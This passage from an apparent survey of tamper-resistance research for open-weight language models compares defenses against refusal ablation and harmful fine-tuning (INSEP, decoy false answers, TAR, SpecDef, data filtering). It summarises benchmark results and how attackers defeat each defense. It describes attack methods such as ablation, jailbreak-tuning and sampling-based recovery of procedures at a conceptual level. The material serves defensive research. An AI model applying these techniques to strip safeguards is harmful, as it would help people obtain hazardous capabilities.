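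Average harm also hides large differences between attacks. LAT's average on Qwen2.5 7B is 0.355, but its scores range from 0.002 under prefilling to 0.862 under the automated search. Someone with the weights can try all five attacks and keep the one that works, so the score under the strongest attack better indicates how well an open-weight model is protected, while the average better indicates how many kinds of attack a defense resists. Brugere and colleagues computed the composite using each measure. The table gives the means over the eight models, or seven for refusal aliases.

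| Defense | Composite with average harm | Composite with strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP's composite score fell 7% under the stricter test, while LAT's fell 58%. INSEP came first on all eight models when the researchers scored by average harm, and on seven when they scored by the strongest attack. The exception was Mistral 7B, where circuit breakers scored slightly higher. INSEP also had drawbacks, the largest on Microsoft's Phi-4, which refused about 22% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests when trained with it. No undefended model in the test refused much more than 10%.

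### How far to trust the comparison

Brugere and colleagues designed the test, chose its measures and ran the rival defenses themselves, and their own defense won. Muhamed and colleagues likewise built the comparison in which decoys did well. Brugere and colleagues used each rival's published default settings, which may not suit every model. To check this, they trained 100 versions of Qwen2.5 7B with INSEP and 100 with each of four rivals, varying the settings. The best composite scores rose to 0.763 for circuit breakers, 0.743 for refusal aliases and 0.730 for ART, still below INSEP's best of 0.949. The default settings had therefore made several rivals look much worse than they could be. A good average can also hide a weakness, since standard ablation still produced harm of 0.824 on the best circuit-breaker version.

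How well circuit breakers withstand ablation depends heavily on the model. Muhamed and colleagues found that standard ablation succeeded against them 0% of the time on Yi-1.5 9B, 6.5% on GLM-4 9B, 35.2% on Mistral 7B, 65.0% on Gemma-2 9B and 77.6% on Qwen3 8B. The near-total failure that Brugere and colleagues report on Qwen2.5 7B is therefore a poor summary of the method, though it is evidence about that model.

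Some of INSEP's lead also comes from parts that other defenses could adopt. When trained without the separability term or the selection of hard cases, INSEP had a composite of 0.692 on Qwen2.5 7B, above the 0.607 for ART, the best rival at default settings. INSEP was also the only defense to include training against compliant openings in this form, and prefilling was one of the five attacks. This had little effect on the ranking, since the mean composite over the eight models without prefilling is 0.789 for INSEP and 0.540 for ART.

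The attacks were adaptive in one respect, because the attacker re-estimated the refusal direction on each defended model. The attacker's example requests largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, which could have made the defense look stronger than it was. But when Brugere and colleagues used unrelated requests on Llama 3.2 1B, harm was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. Searching more widely for a place to measure the direction raised the worst-case harm on the defended model to 0.328. A version of INSEP that is trained against this search, and needs more compute, reduced it to 0.133.

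Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to look for additional refusal directions, but no attacker in the comparison tried this against the defended model. This is a serious omission because INSEP works by spoiling the difference-of-means estimate, and an optimized direction doesn't depend on that estimate. Ablating several local directions was the strongest attack against INSEP on average, with a mean harm of 0.113, and might be a starting point for a better one. Brugere and colleagues say that the defense makes attacks based on estimation harder and doesn't rule out others.

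An attacker can also fine-tune the model on harmful data without looking for a direction. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning produced harm of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defense. ART has the same limitation. Kuo and colleagues found that ART alone did not change the success of fine-tuning.

### Letting refusal go and making the answers unreliable

All these defenses fail once the attacker removes refusal, because the model then gives the answers it was trained to withhold. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that ablation will succeed and trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers afterwards. An attacker who follows instructions for something dangerous may spend considerable time and money before finding out they don't work. If many answers contain such errors and nothing shows which ones, the model is much less useful as a source.

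To make training examples, Russinovich collected hazardous chemical and biological requests that the model consistently refused, removed the refusal direction from a copy of the model, and had the copy answer the requests. The copy then rewrote each answer to make one critical element wrong while changing as little else as possible. Automated checks rejected rewrites with hedges, disclaimers or other visible signs of falsification.

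Training uses the same weights in two states. In one state, a simulated ablation is active and the model learns to produce the false answers. In the other, there is no ablation and the model learns to behave as before. The loss is

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2L_KL

L_decoy is low when the ablated model gives the false answers high probability. L_refuse is low when the unablated model gives its original refusals high probability, and L_KL measures how far the unablated model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's. Russinovich recomputes the refusal direction every 100 steps so that the simulated attack removes the current direction as the model changes.

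A second stage uses preference optimization. Russinovich ablates the current model, samples 16 answers to each training request and has another language model judge them. Training then makes fatally flawed answers more likely than useful ones. An answer is fatally flawed if its procedure fails as written. The process can run for up to eight rounds. Both stages were necessary, because with preference optimization alone, only 4.7% of Qwen3 14B's answers were fatally flawed.

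To test whether training can make a behavior depend on the attack, Russinovich trained the same model to write a harmless marker phrase, either with or without the simulated ablation, and kept the other conditions the same. After training with simulated ablation, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. After training without it, the rates were 78.31% and 0.14%. The model's state during training therefore determined when the behavior appeared.

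Seven of the eight models Russinovich tested met the criteria set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for ablated models without the defense. Ordinary measures of attack success barely reflect this difference, so a developer who tested only for compliance would conclude that the defense had failed. On one group of StrongREJECT requests, the ablated Qwen3 14B scored 0.74 with the defense and 0.79 without it, because the false answers were as specific and convincing as real ones.

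The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer would work. A human expert confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws GPT-4.1 reported but also found flaws in many answers it had passed, including answers from undefended models. Adjusting for the expert's judgments roughly halved the estimated benefit, though it remained positive for the passing models that the expert audited.

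An attacker can also sample many answers to the same request and combine the most common values. With 64 samples per request, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3 14B, 25% on Gemma 4 31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5 27B. These rates are rough because each model was tested on only 24 requests. They also depend on how the model errs, since taking the most common values filters out errors that vary between samples but can keep a mistake that the model repeats.

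Retraining the ablated model helped the attacker mainly when the new data contained correct information. On Qwen3 14B, training for compliance alone left more than half of the answers to new requests fatally flawed. Fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the answers became vaguer and stated no more correct details than before. Fine-tuning on another model's hazardous answers reduced the share to 29.5%, not far above the 20.4% for an ablated model with no defense. The same training on deliberately false answers brought no improvement. The defense is therefore most useful for information that the attacker cannot easily get from other sources, including other open-weight models.

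This training does nothing against ordinary jailbreaks, because prompts don't change the weights or activate the false answers. It took about 30 hours for Gemma 4 31B, whereas ablating a model takes minutes on consumer hardware, though the developer only has to do the training once.

The false answers can themselves be dangerous, because a procedure that fails can still hurt someone. In a check of the defended models' output, 6.9% of answers were judged potentially more hazardous than the correct version, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download an ablated model for legitimate reasons could also receive confident false answers without knowing they were planted. Russinovich released none of the defended models and says any release would need a notice warning users about altered copies.

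## Tamper-resistant training against harmful fine-tuning

Attackers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples don't need to find a refusal direction, so defenses such as INSEP and ART do little to stop them. To prepare for this attack, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the next copy stays safer. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

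The threat model is an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but only with limited compute, such as enough for 500 training steps. An attacker with a large share of the compute needed for pretraining could train a model without safeguards instead. The threat model excludes jailbreaks.

TAR can reinforce two kinds of safeguard, refusal and restricted knowledge. Under restricted knowledge, the model should do no better than guessing on questions about a dangerous subject. The researchers measured this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores about 25%. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous material but not hazardous itself.

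### A simulated attack inside the training loop

TAR starts with a safeguard that does not have to resist tampering. To restrict knowledge of a dangerous subject, the researchers assign a fixed random vector to each token of text on that subject and train the model's activations to line up with those vectors. They train on other text at the same time so that the model keeps the rest of its knowledge. For refusal, they start from a chat model that already refuses.

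The second stage is a loop. In each round, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the current weights θ for 64 steps on harmful data, which gives the attacked weights attack(θ). They measure how far the attack succeeded, update θ to make it less successful, and discard the copy. They ran 750 rounds for restricted knowledge and 100 for refusal. The objective is to find the θ that minimizes

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

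The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, and E is the average over several kinds of simulated attack. The retain loss applies to the model the developer will release. It is the usual prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and its activations before the loop began. The λ values weight the two losses.

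Updating θ is difficult because the loss depends on the attacked weights, while the developer can change only the starting weights. An exact update would have to trace how a small change in θ carries through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this with a straight-through approximation. They write

attack(θ) = θ + δ

where δ is the total change the attack makes, and treat δ as a constant. Moving θ by some amount then moves the attacked weights by the same amount, so the researchers can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to θ. ART uses the same shortcut for ablation.

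To see what the approximation leaves out, suppose a model has a single weight and each attack step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the value the attacker wants. After 64 steps, only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, of any change in the starting weight remains, whereas under the approximation all of it does. The update still goes in the right direction, but it helps far less than calculated. Real networks have many weights and many places where an attack could end up, so only experiments can show how well the approximation works.

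Simulating attacks takes a lot of computation even with this shortcut. To save time, the researchers treat the intermediate states of one 64-step attack as the results of shorter attacks. For example, measuring the loss at every fourth step gives 16 attacked models from one run. Training an 8-billion-parameter model still took eight data-center GPUs, and the researchers list the computation required as an obstacle to using TAR on larger models.

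### Why TAR maximizes entropy

An attacker who wants to restore restricted knowledge trains the model to reduce its cross-entropy on text about the subject. Earlier researchers tried to counter this by training the model to have the highest possible cross-entropy after a simulated attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the cross-entropy rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but then fell quickly, so the attacker only had to train for longer. Maximizing cross-entropy can also make the developer's own training diverge.

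They therefore maximize entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If pᵢ is the probability of token i,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is highest, at log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally probable. Its difference from cross-entropy is easiest to see with a vocabulary of four tokens, where the first is correct.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
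|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A model that puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens has a very high cross-entropy, but its entropy is as low as if those tokens were right. High entropy requires the model to spread its probability across many tokens. This also limits how low the attacker's loss can go, because predicting text well requires concentrating probability on the right tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives a loss of 11.5.

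With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. In one longer test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps; a loss of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the correct token. The same attack recovered the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps from a model with an existing safeguard called LLMU. When the researchers varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer ones gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power.

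For refusal, the researchers use a preference loss instead of maximizing uncertainty, because the attacked model should still write a coherent refusal. The simulated attack trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, and the loss is low if the copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer afterwards.

### Strong results for knowledge, weak ones for refusal

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the restriction of knowledge in Llama-3 8B against 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The attacks varied in their data, length and method, and most ran for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column covers the MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted one.

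| Restricted subject | No defense | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | LLMU after attacks (average) | Other subjects: no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

LLMU did best among the rival methods compared, yet attackers on average regained about three quarters of the biosecurity accuracy it had removed. With TAR, they regained about a sixth, but TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points, far more than circuit breakers did.

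A developer who could accept slightly weaker protection would get a more capable model. Giving the tamper-resistance loss a quarter of its usual weight raised average biosecurity accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%, but accuracy on other subjects recovered from 54.7% to 62.5%.

Nearly all the persistence came from the loop. The initial safeguard alone held biosecurity accuracy to 27.3% before an attack, but attacks raised it to 61.6%. The loop alone gave 47.3% before an attack and 35.5% afterwards, so the initial safeguard mainly serves to hide the knowledge from people who don't tamper with the model.

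TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks were simulated during training. One two-stage attack had broken an earlier version of TAR, bringing biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step version of that attack to the training loop, much longer versions reached only 29.7%. They took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, good results against known attacks are weak evidence of resistance to attacks that nobody simulated, and the researchers report that TAR's resistance varied for some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those simulated in training.

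People download open-weight models partly to fine-tune them, and TAR still allowed this. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But the researchers warn that users would have to keep restricted material out of their training data, since even accidental contamination could make the model perform poorly.

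The refusal version was much less successful. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3 8B and 63.9% with TAR. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational answers from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Circuit breakers did worse than no added defense, at 84.8%, so the tamper resistance that other researchers have found in them does not hold in every test. The refusal version of TAR may have done worse partly because it had only 100 rounds of training. Refusal may also be harder to protect, because the attacked model can still write the harmful answer and the attacker only has to make it prefer that answer to a refusal.

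### What happened when others ran the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the biosecurity version of TAR, along with RepNoise, an earlier defense that trains a model's representations of harmful text to look like noise. They attacked the developers' released models, mostly using the kinds of attack that each defense was supposed to withstand.

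Both defenses were very sensitive to how the tester set up the attack. Results changed with chance variation between runs, the software implementation, small adjustments to the fine-tuning procedure, and how the tester presented questions and read the answers. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random element. The figures that TAR's developers had reported fell within the range of the new results, but the best run of each attack brought biosecurity accuracy above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. An attacker can repeat an attack as often as the budget allows and keep the best outcome, so a defense that works in most runs can still be defeated.

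They also criticized averaging results across attacks. The version of the TAR test they examined had 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only 2 were of the type that most clearly defeated TAR, so the success of those attacks hardly affected the average. They argue that the worst case matters more for security.

Qi and colleagues found that neither TAR nor RepNoise had removed what it was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep, which contained no restricted material, largely restored the restricted knowledge. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples brought back much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training on unrelated text could not have restored the information if it had been gone. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked by making the early part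 of fine-tuning unstable, which would obstruct an attacker without deleting anything.

TAR's developers accepted several of these points. They found a good deal of restricted material in the supposedly harmless text in their training set, and they trained new models on cleaned data. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new biosecurity model no longer revealed its knowledge when the question format changed, but they also found it too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions. The developers traced the unusual consistency of their first results to a software bug that had made the randomness in their tests overlap with the randomness in training. After fixing it, they too saw results vary at 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they maintain that protection is consistent up to 500. Qi and colleagues quote an earlier claim of resistance to up to 5,000 steps, whereas the version of *Tamper-Resistant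 Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* published in 2025 claims "hundreds of steps".

TAR's resistance to fine-tuning also depends on the attacker's settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many steps an attacker needs to reach 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. At the slowest setting, TAR's accuracy was still 31% when the test ended after about 500 steps. At the fastest, it reached 60% after about 66. An unlearned model without special protection against fine-tuning took about 20 steps, and a model with no safeguard took 10. Rosati and colleagues tested all the methods on a slightly newer Llama than TAR's developers had used, and their copy of TAR may have been weaker than the original. If these figures are representative, an attacker needs about three times as many steps against TAR as against the unlearned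 model, which is still very few.

Other defenses besides TAR have also done worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. In a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), Casper and colleagues observed that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers ran the attacks, the best defenses lasted several hundred. This difference could arise even if the developers were careful, because they had to stop looking for attacks at some point and would not have published a defense in a form that had already failed their own tests.

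Qi and colleagues compare partial protection, which they don't dismiss as worthless, to the rating of safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but buyers can use it because it specifies the tools and the time. Qi and colleagues ask developers of tamper-resistant models to be equally specific.

### A common test for 21 models

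TamperBench is an attempt to provide such a standard test. Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two fine-tune on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and two on harmful data. In each pair, one attack changes all the weights and the other trains only an adapter. A fifth fine-tunes on harmful data in several languages. Three more are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak technique. The last alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

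An automated search tried 40 settings for every combination of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials. For each combination, the researchers kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value. For example, a model that scored 0.45 before the attack had to score at least 0.405 afterwards.

The 10% limit on lost utility excludes attacks that badly damage the model's capabilities. With no limit, the settings that maximized the StrongREJECT score for one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests, but its answers may be of little use. A real attacker might accept a loss larger than 10%, so the scores measured under the limit are conservative.

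All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without an added defense, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, with a mean score of 0.82 when it updated all weights and 0.81 when it trained an adapter, so an attacker gains little from using a more sophisticated method. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusal, raising Llama-3 8B's average score to 0.35.

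Post-training by the developer had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. Qwen3 chat models were somewhat harder to tamper with than their base models. The 4-billion-parameter chat model had an average score of 0.76 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the chat models scored higher than their base models. Their harmful answers after the attack were better written, although the chat models refused no less often than their base models.

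Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3 8B with an added defense, each using weights released by the defense's developers. The defenses were TAR, circuit breakers, ReFAT, latent adversarial training and CRL, which extends circuit breaking. CRL hardly changed the worst score, from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.87. TAR lowered it by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five.

But TAR's MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. This loss makes the improvement in safety harder to interpret. Vague or unconvincing answers score lower on StrongREJECT, so some of the 0.12 may reflect lost ability instead of a safeguard that survived.

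Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on each of three models, using the settings the original papers recommend. Four defenses, including Booster, left the average score across malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, but the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

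Larger models were no safer in a smaller experiment with 30 trials per attack. After adapter fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. A larger model probably gives more specific and convincing answers once it stops refusing.

### Where tuned defenses helped

Several of the defenses had been designed for weaker attackers, and their recommended settings may not suit a new model. Hossain and colleagues therefore also ran a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps on data of which only 2% was harmful. They tuned Booster and a variant of TAR to resist this attack as well as possible, then searched again for the best attacks on the resulting models, so the attacker could adjust to the tuned defense.

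Under these conditions, Booster reduced the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3 8B base model. The TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama-3 8B chat model. In five of six cases, the tuned defense also reduced capability less than the same defense did at its recommended settings. Against full-strength adapter fine-tuning, however, the score was at least 0.82 for every defense, tuned or not.

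The value of these methods depends on who fine-tunes the model. A small share of harmful examples could end up in otherwise ordinary data by accident, or a customer could slip them past the filters of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. A defense like the tuned Booster would help in both cases. But someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to dilute the harmful data or to stop after 64 steps.

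### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Better training might still produce a defense that survives full-strength fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues prove that one broad approach cannot work. Defenses of this kind leave the model's behavior unchanged and try to make further training take longer. An attacker can undo them with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. How large a step can safely be depends on the loss's curvature, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by

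1 − η × curvature

where η is the step size. With η = 1, the error in the second direction would vanish in one step, but the error in the first would grow almost a million times larger. With η = 0.000001, the error in the first direction vanishes at once, and the error in the second takes about 693,000 steps to halve. A single steep direction can therefore slow down learning in all the others.

Rosati and colleagues identify three ways to make training slower. The first is to trap the attacker's training in a region where the loss is high but any small change to the weights raises it further. Such regions are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape. The second is to start the model far from the weights the attacker wants, but pretrained models are already close to the weights for most tasks, and attempts to move them away have failed. The third is to increase the curvature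 of the loss.

The curvature of a model's loss can rise without any change in what the model does. For example, suppose a model with two weights computes b × a × x, and its loss is half the squared error on the input x = 1. The curvature with respect to b is then a². With a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the curvature is 1. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the output is still 1, but the curvature is 1,000,000. The defense SpecDef does this to a real network by making a few weight matrices stretch certain directions much more and adding layers that shrink them back.

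In non-adversarial tests, SpecDef was more effective than any earlier method. With a large enough multiplier, every attempt to fine-tune Llama-3.1 8B diverged, even with optimizers designed to handle curvature, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point at most. Modifying ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. But SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning just as thoroughly, and the researchers say it is not secure. In the two-weight example, anyone can recover the original model by multiplying 1,000 by 0.001.

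A cleverer developer might hide the change so that nobody could undo it with a simple multiplication. The researchers' two theorems address this possibility. The first concerns which parts of a network can supply the curvature. It assumes a feed-forward network, in which each layer passes its output to the next, and inputs of bounded size. It also assumes that the functions between the weight matrices don't amplify their inputs much or have large slopes or curvatures. The researchers argue that the components of modern transformers meet these conditions closely enough. Under these conditions, the curvature can grow without limit only if the largest singular value of a weight matrix does. This value is the most that the matrix can stretch any input.

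The second theorem gives the cost of reversing the change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. An attacker can replace each matrix with a product of k matrices that together do the same thing and each stretch by no more than

M^(1/k)

This requires at most (k − 1) × n additional layers. If M is 1,000,000, using two matrices in place of one reduces the maximum stretch to 1,000, using three reduces it to 100, and using six reduces it to 10. If the developer squares M to 1,000,000,000,000, the attacker needs only twice as many matrices, twelve instead of six, to keep the maximum stretch at 10.

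The experiments were consistent with this. The researchers applied SpecDef to every layer of a 360-million-parameter model with a multiplier of 10 million. Restoring normal fine-tuning took about ten times as many parameters, which raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Those increases are too small to stop an attacker, but the same tenfold growth would turn a 70-billion-parameter model into one with 700 billion, which few individuals could train. SpecDef could therefore usefully delay attackers with modest means on a large model, provided that no attack requires fewer resources. The researchers think such an attack is unlikely, but the theorem does not rule it out, because it gives only a sufficient amount of resources, not the minimum.

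### What the limit covers

Rosati and colleagues describe their result as "*provably* ruling out" the control of training speed as a route to security, but the proof covers only defenses that raise curvature and keep the model's behavior the same. The case against traps and distant starting points rests on earlier experiments and theory about typical networks, not on the two theorems. The second theorem also bounds how far each matrix stretches its inputs, but training speed depends on how those stretches combine across layers. In the experiment on the small model, moderate values in many layers multiplied together and made training unstable again, so the attacker needed more layers there than when SpecDef had changed only one.

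TAR does not fit the definition exactly, because it changes what the model can answer before anyone attacks it. Still, the instability that Qi and colleagues saw in TAR suggests that much of its resistance comes from curvature. Rosati and colleagues also built an attack from their theory and report that it defeats earlier defenses. They found that optimizers that take curvature into account undo those defenses much more easily than they undo SpecDef. These results are experimental evidence, though not proof, that the limit extends to TAR and similar methods.

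The result doesn't rule out defenses that use methods other than slowing down training. Rosati and colleagues suggest borrowing from conventional computer security. With hardware attestation, a model would run only on machines that can prove they are in an approved state. Functional encryption would let people compute particular outputs without seeing the weights, and compilation would turn the model into a program that is hard to modify. All three would restrict what people can do with a downloaded model, so a developer who used them would give up some of the openness that makes open-weight models useful.

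A developer can also leave the attacker less to recover. The theorems concern how fast a model learns from the attacker's data, and faster training cannot supply facts missing from both the weights and the data. Russinovich's false answers already rely on this, because retraining helped the attacker mainly when it added correct information from elsewhere. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data applies the same principle before the model learns anything a safeguard would have to hide.

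## Filtering training data so that there is less to unlock

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models on data filtered to remove biology that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. They measured the models' knowledge of it with the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the benchmark that TAR's developers also used.

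### What the filters removed

The filter has two stages. The first searches documents for technical terms that a language model had picked out of scientific papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks, so this stage handles most of the data with almost no compute. In the second stage, a small classifier identifies which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples, some of them labeled by experts.

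A developer can also skip the classifier and remove everything the keywords catch. The "strong" filter did this throughout training. The "weak" filter did it for the first 500 billion tokens and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific and instructional text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models went through some of the remaining text more than once.

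Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP questions right, so the researchers first made two revised versions. One leaves out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the rest. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
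| Documents removed, final stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Restricted subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Restricted subject, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when answers were rated separately, but in the multiple-choice version they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Circuit breakers on the unfiltered model did slightly better than filtering in the multiple-choice version and slightly worse when answers were rated separately. The filter had an advantage in both versions because its keywords came from a collection that included the papers behind the questions.

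MMLU scores fell by at most 1.7 points, far less than the drop TAR caused on unrelated subjects. The model trained with the weak filter has a higher general average almost entirely because of one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. Differences of a point or two between these models therefore probably mean little.

Filtering also added little to the computation needed for training. The weak filter added 0.61%, and using both stages throughout would add 0.83%. But a developer has to filter before pretraining, and one who later finds a gap in the filter has to pretrain again. People who build on someone else's model cannot use the method. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune (2025) that such work is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups, and that companies reveal little about their own pretraining. OpenAI does state that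 it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model.

### Guarded and absent knowledge

In the two-number model of refusal, the first number determines whether a language model refuses and the second represents the knowledge it needs to answer. Suppose a harmful request produces (3, 2) in a model that knows the answer and (3, 0) in one that never learned it. Ablating the refusal direction changes these to (0, 2) and (0, 0). Both models now comply, but the second still lacks the knowledge to answer.

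The same holds for real activations. Ablation turns x into (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)x, which depends only on x and the direction, so it cannot contain a fact that was missing from both. Abliteration likewise only removes the direction from the weights. Activation addition does add something, but it is the same vector for every question. To build a vector that supplied a specific missing fact, an attacker would already need to know the fact.

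An attacker who faces a filtered model therefore has to instill knowledge instead of removing a safeguard. This requires text on the subject and enough training for the model to answer questions the text does not directly address. The attacker still has an easier job than a developer installing refusal, because the new knowledge does not have to be selective or persistent.

The researchers did not test ablation, because their models had no chat training and so no trained refusal to ablate. Their closest test was an attack that optimized a change to the activations until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change to other questions. The attack failed against the filtered models when each answer was rated separately. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because it found general tricks for choosing among options. Leftover knowledge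 could also explain that result, since filtering had not reduced multiple-choice scores to chance.

### How much retraining filtering withstands

To teach the models the missing subject, the researchers fine-tuned them on scientific papers about it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Some runs changed all the weights, and others trained only an adapter. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. The direct comparison covered circuit breakers, alone and combined with latent adversarial training. The researchers left out TAR because it requires a lot of compute and had performed poorly in earlier outside tests.

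The clearest evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge comes from fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which can disturb a safeguard but can't supply missing facts. This fine-tuning quickly made circuit breakers ineffective but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the restricted subject.

Even so, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. *Deep Ignorance* agrees that extra steps are cheap and expects data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and the paper suggests that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands. The papers used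 in its own attack were already published, though, so an attacker would spend much of that money on working out which ones to choose.

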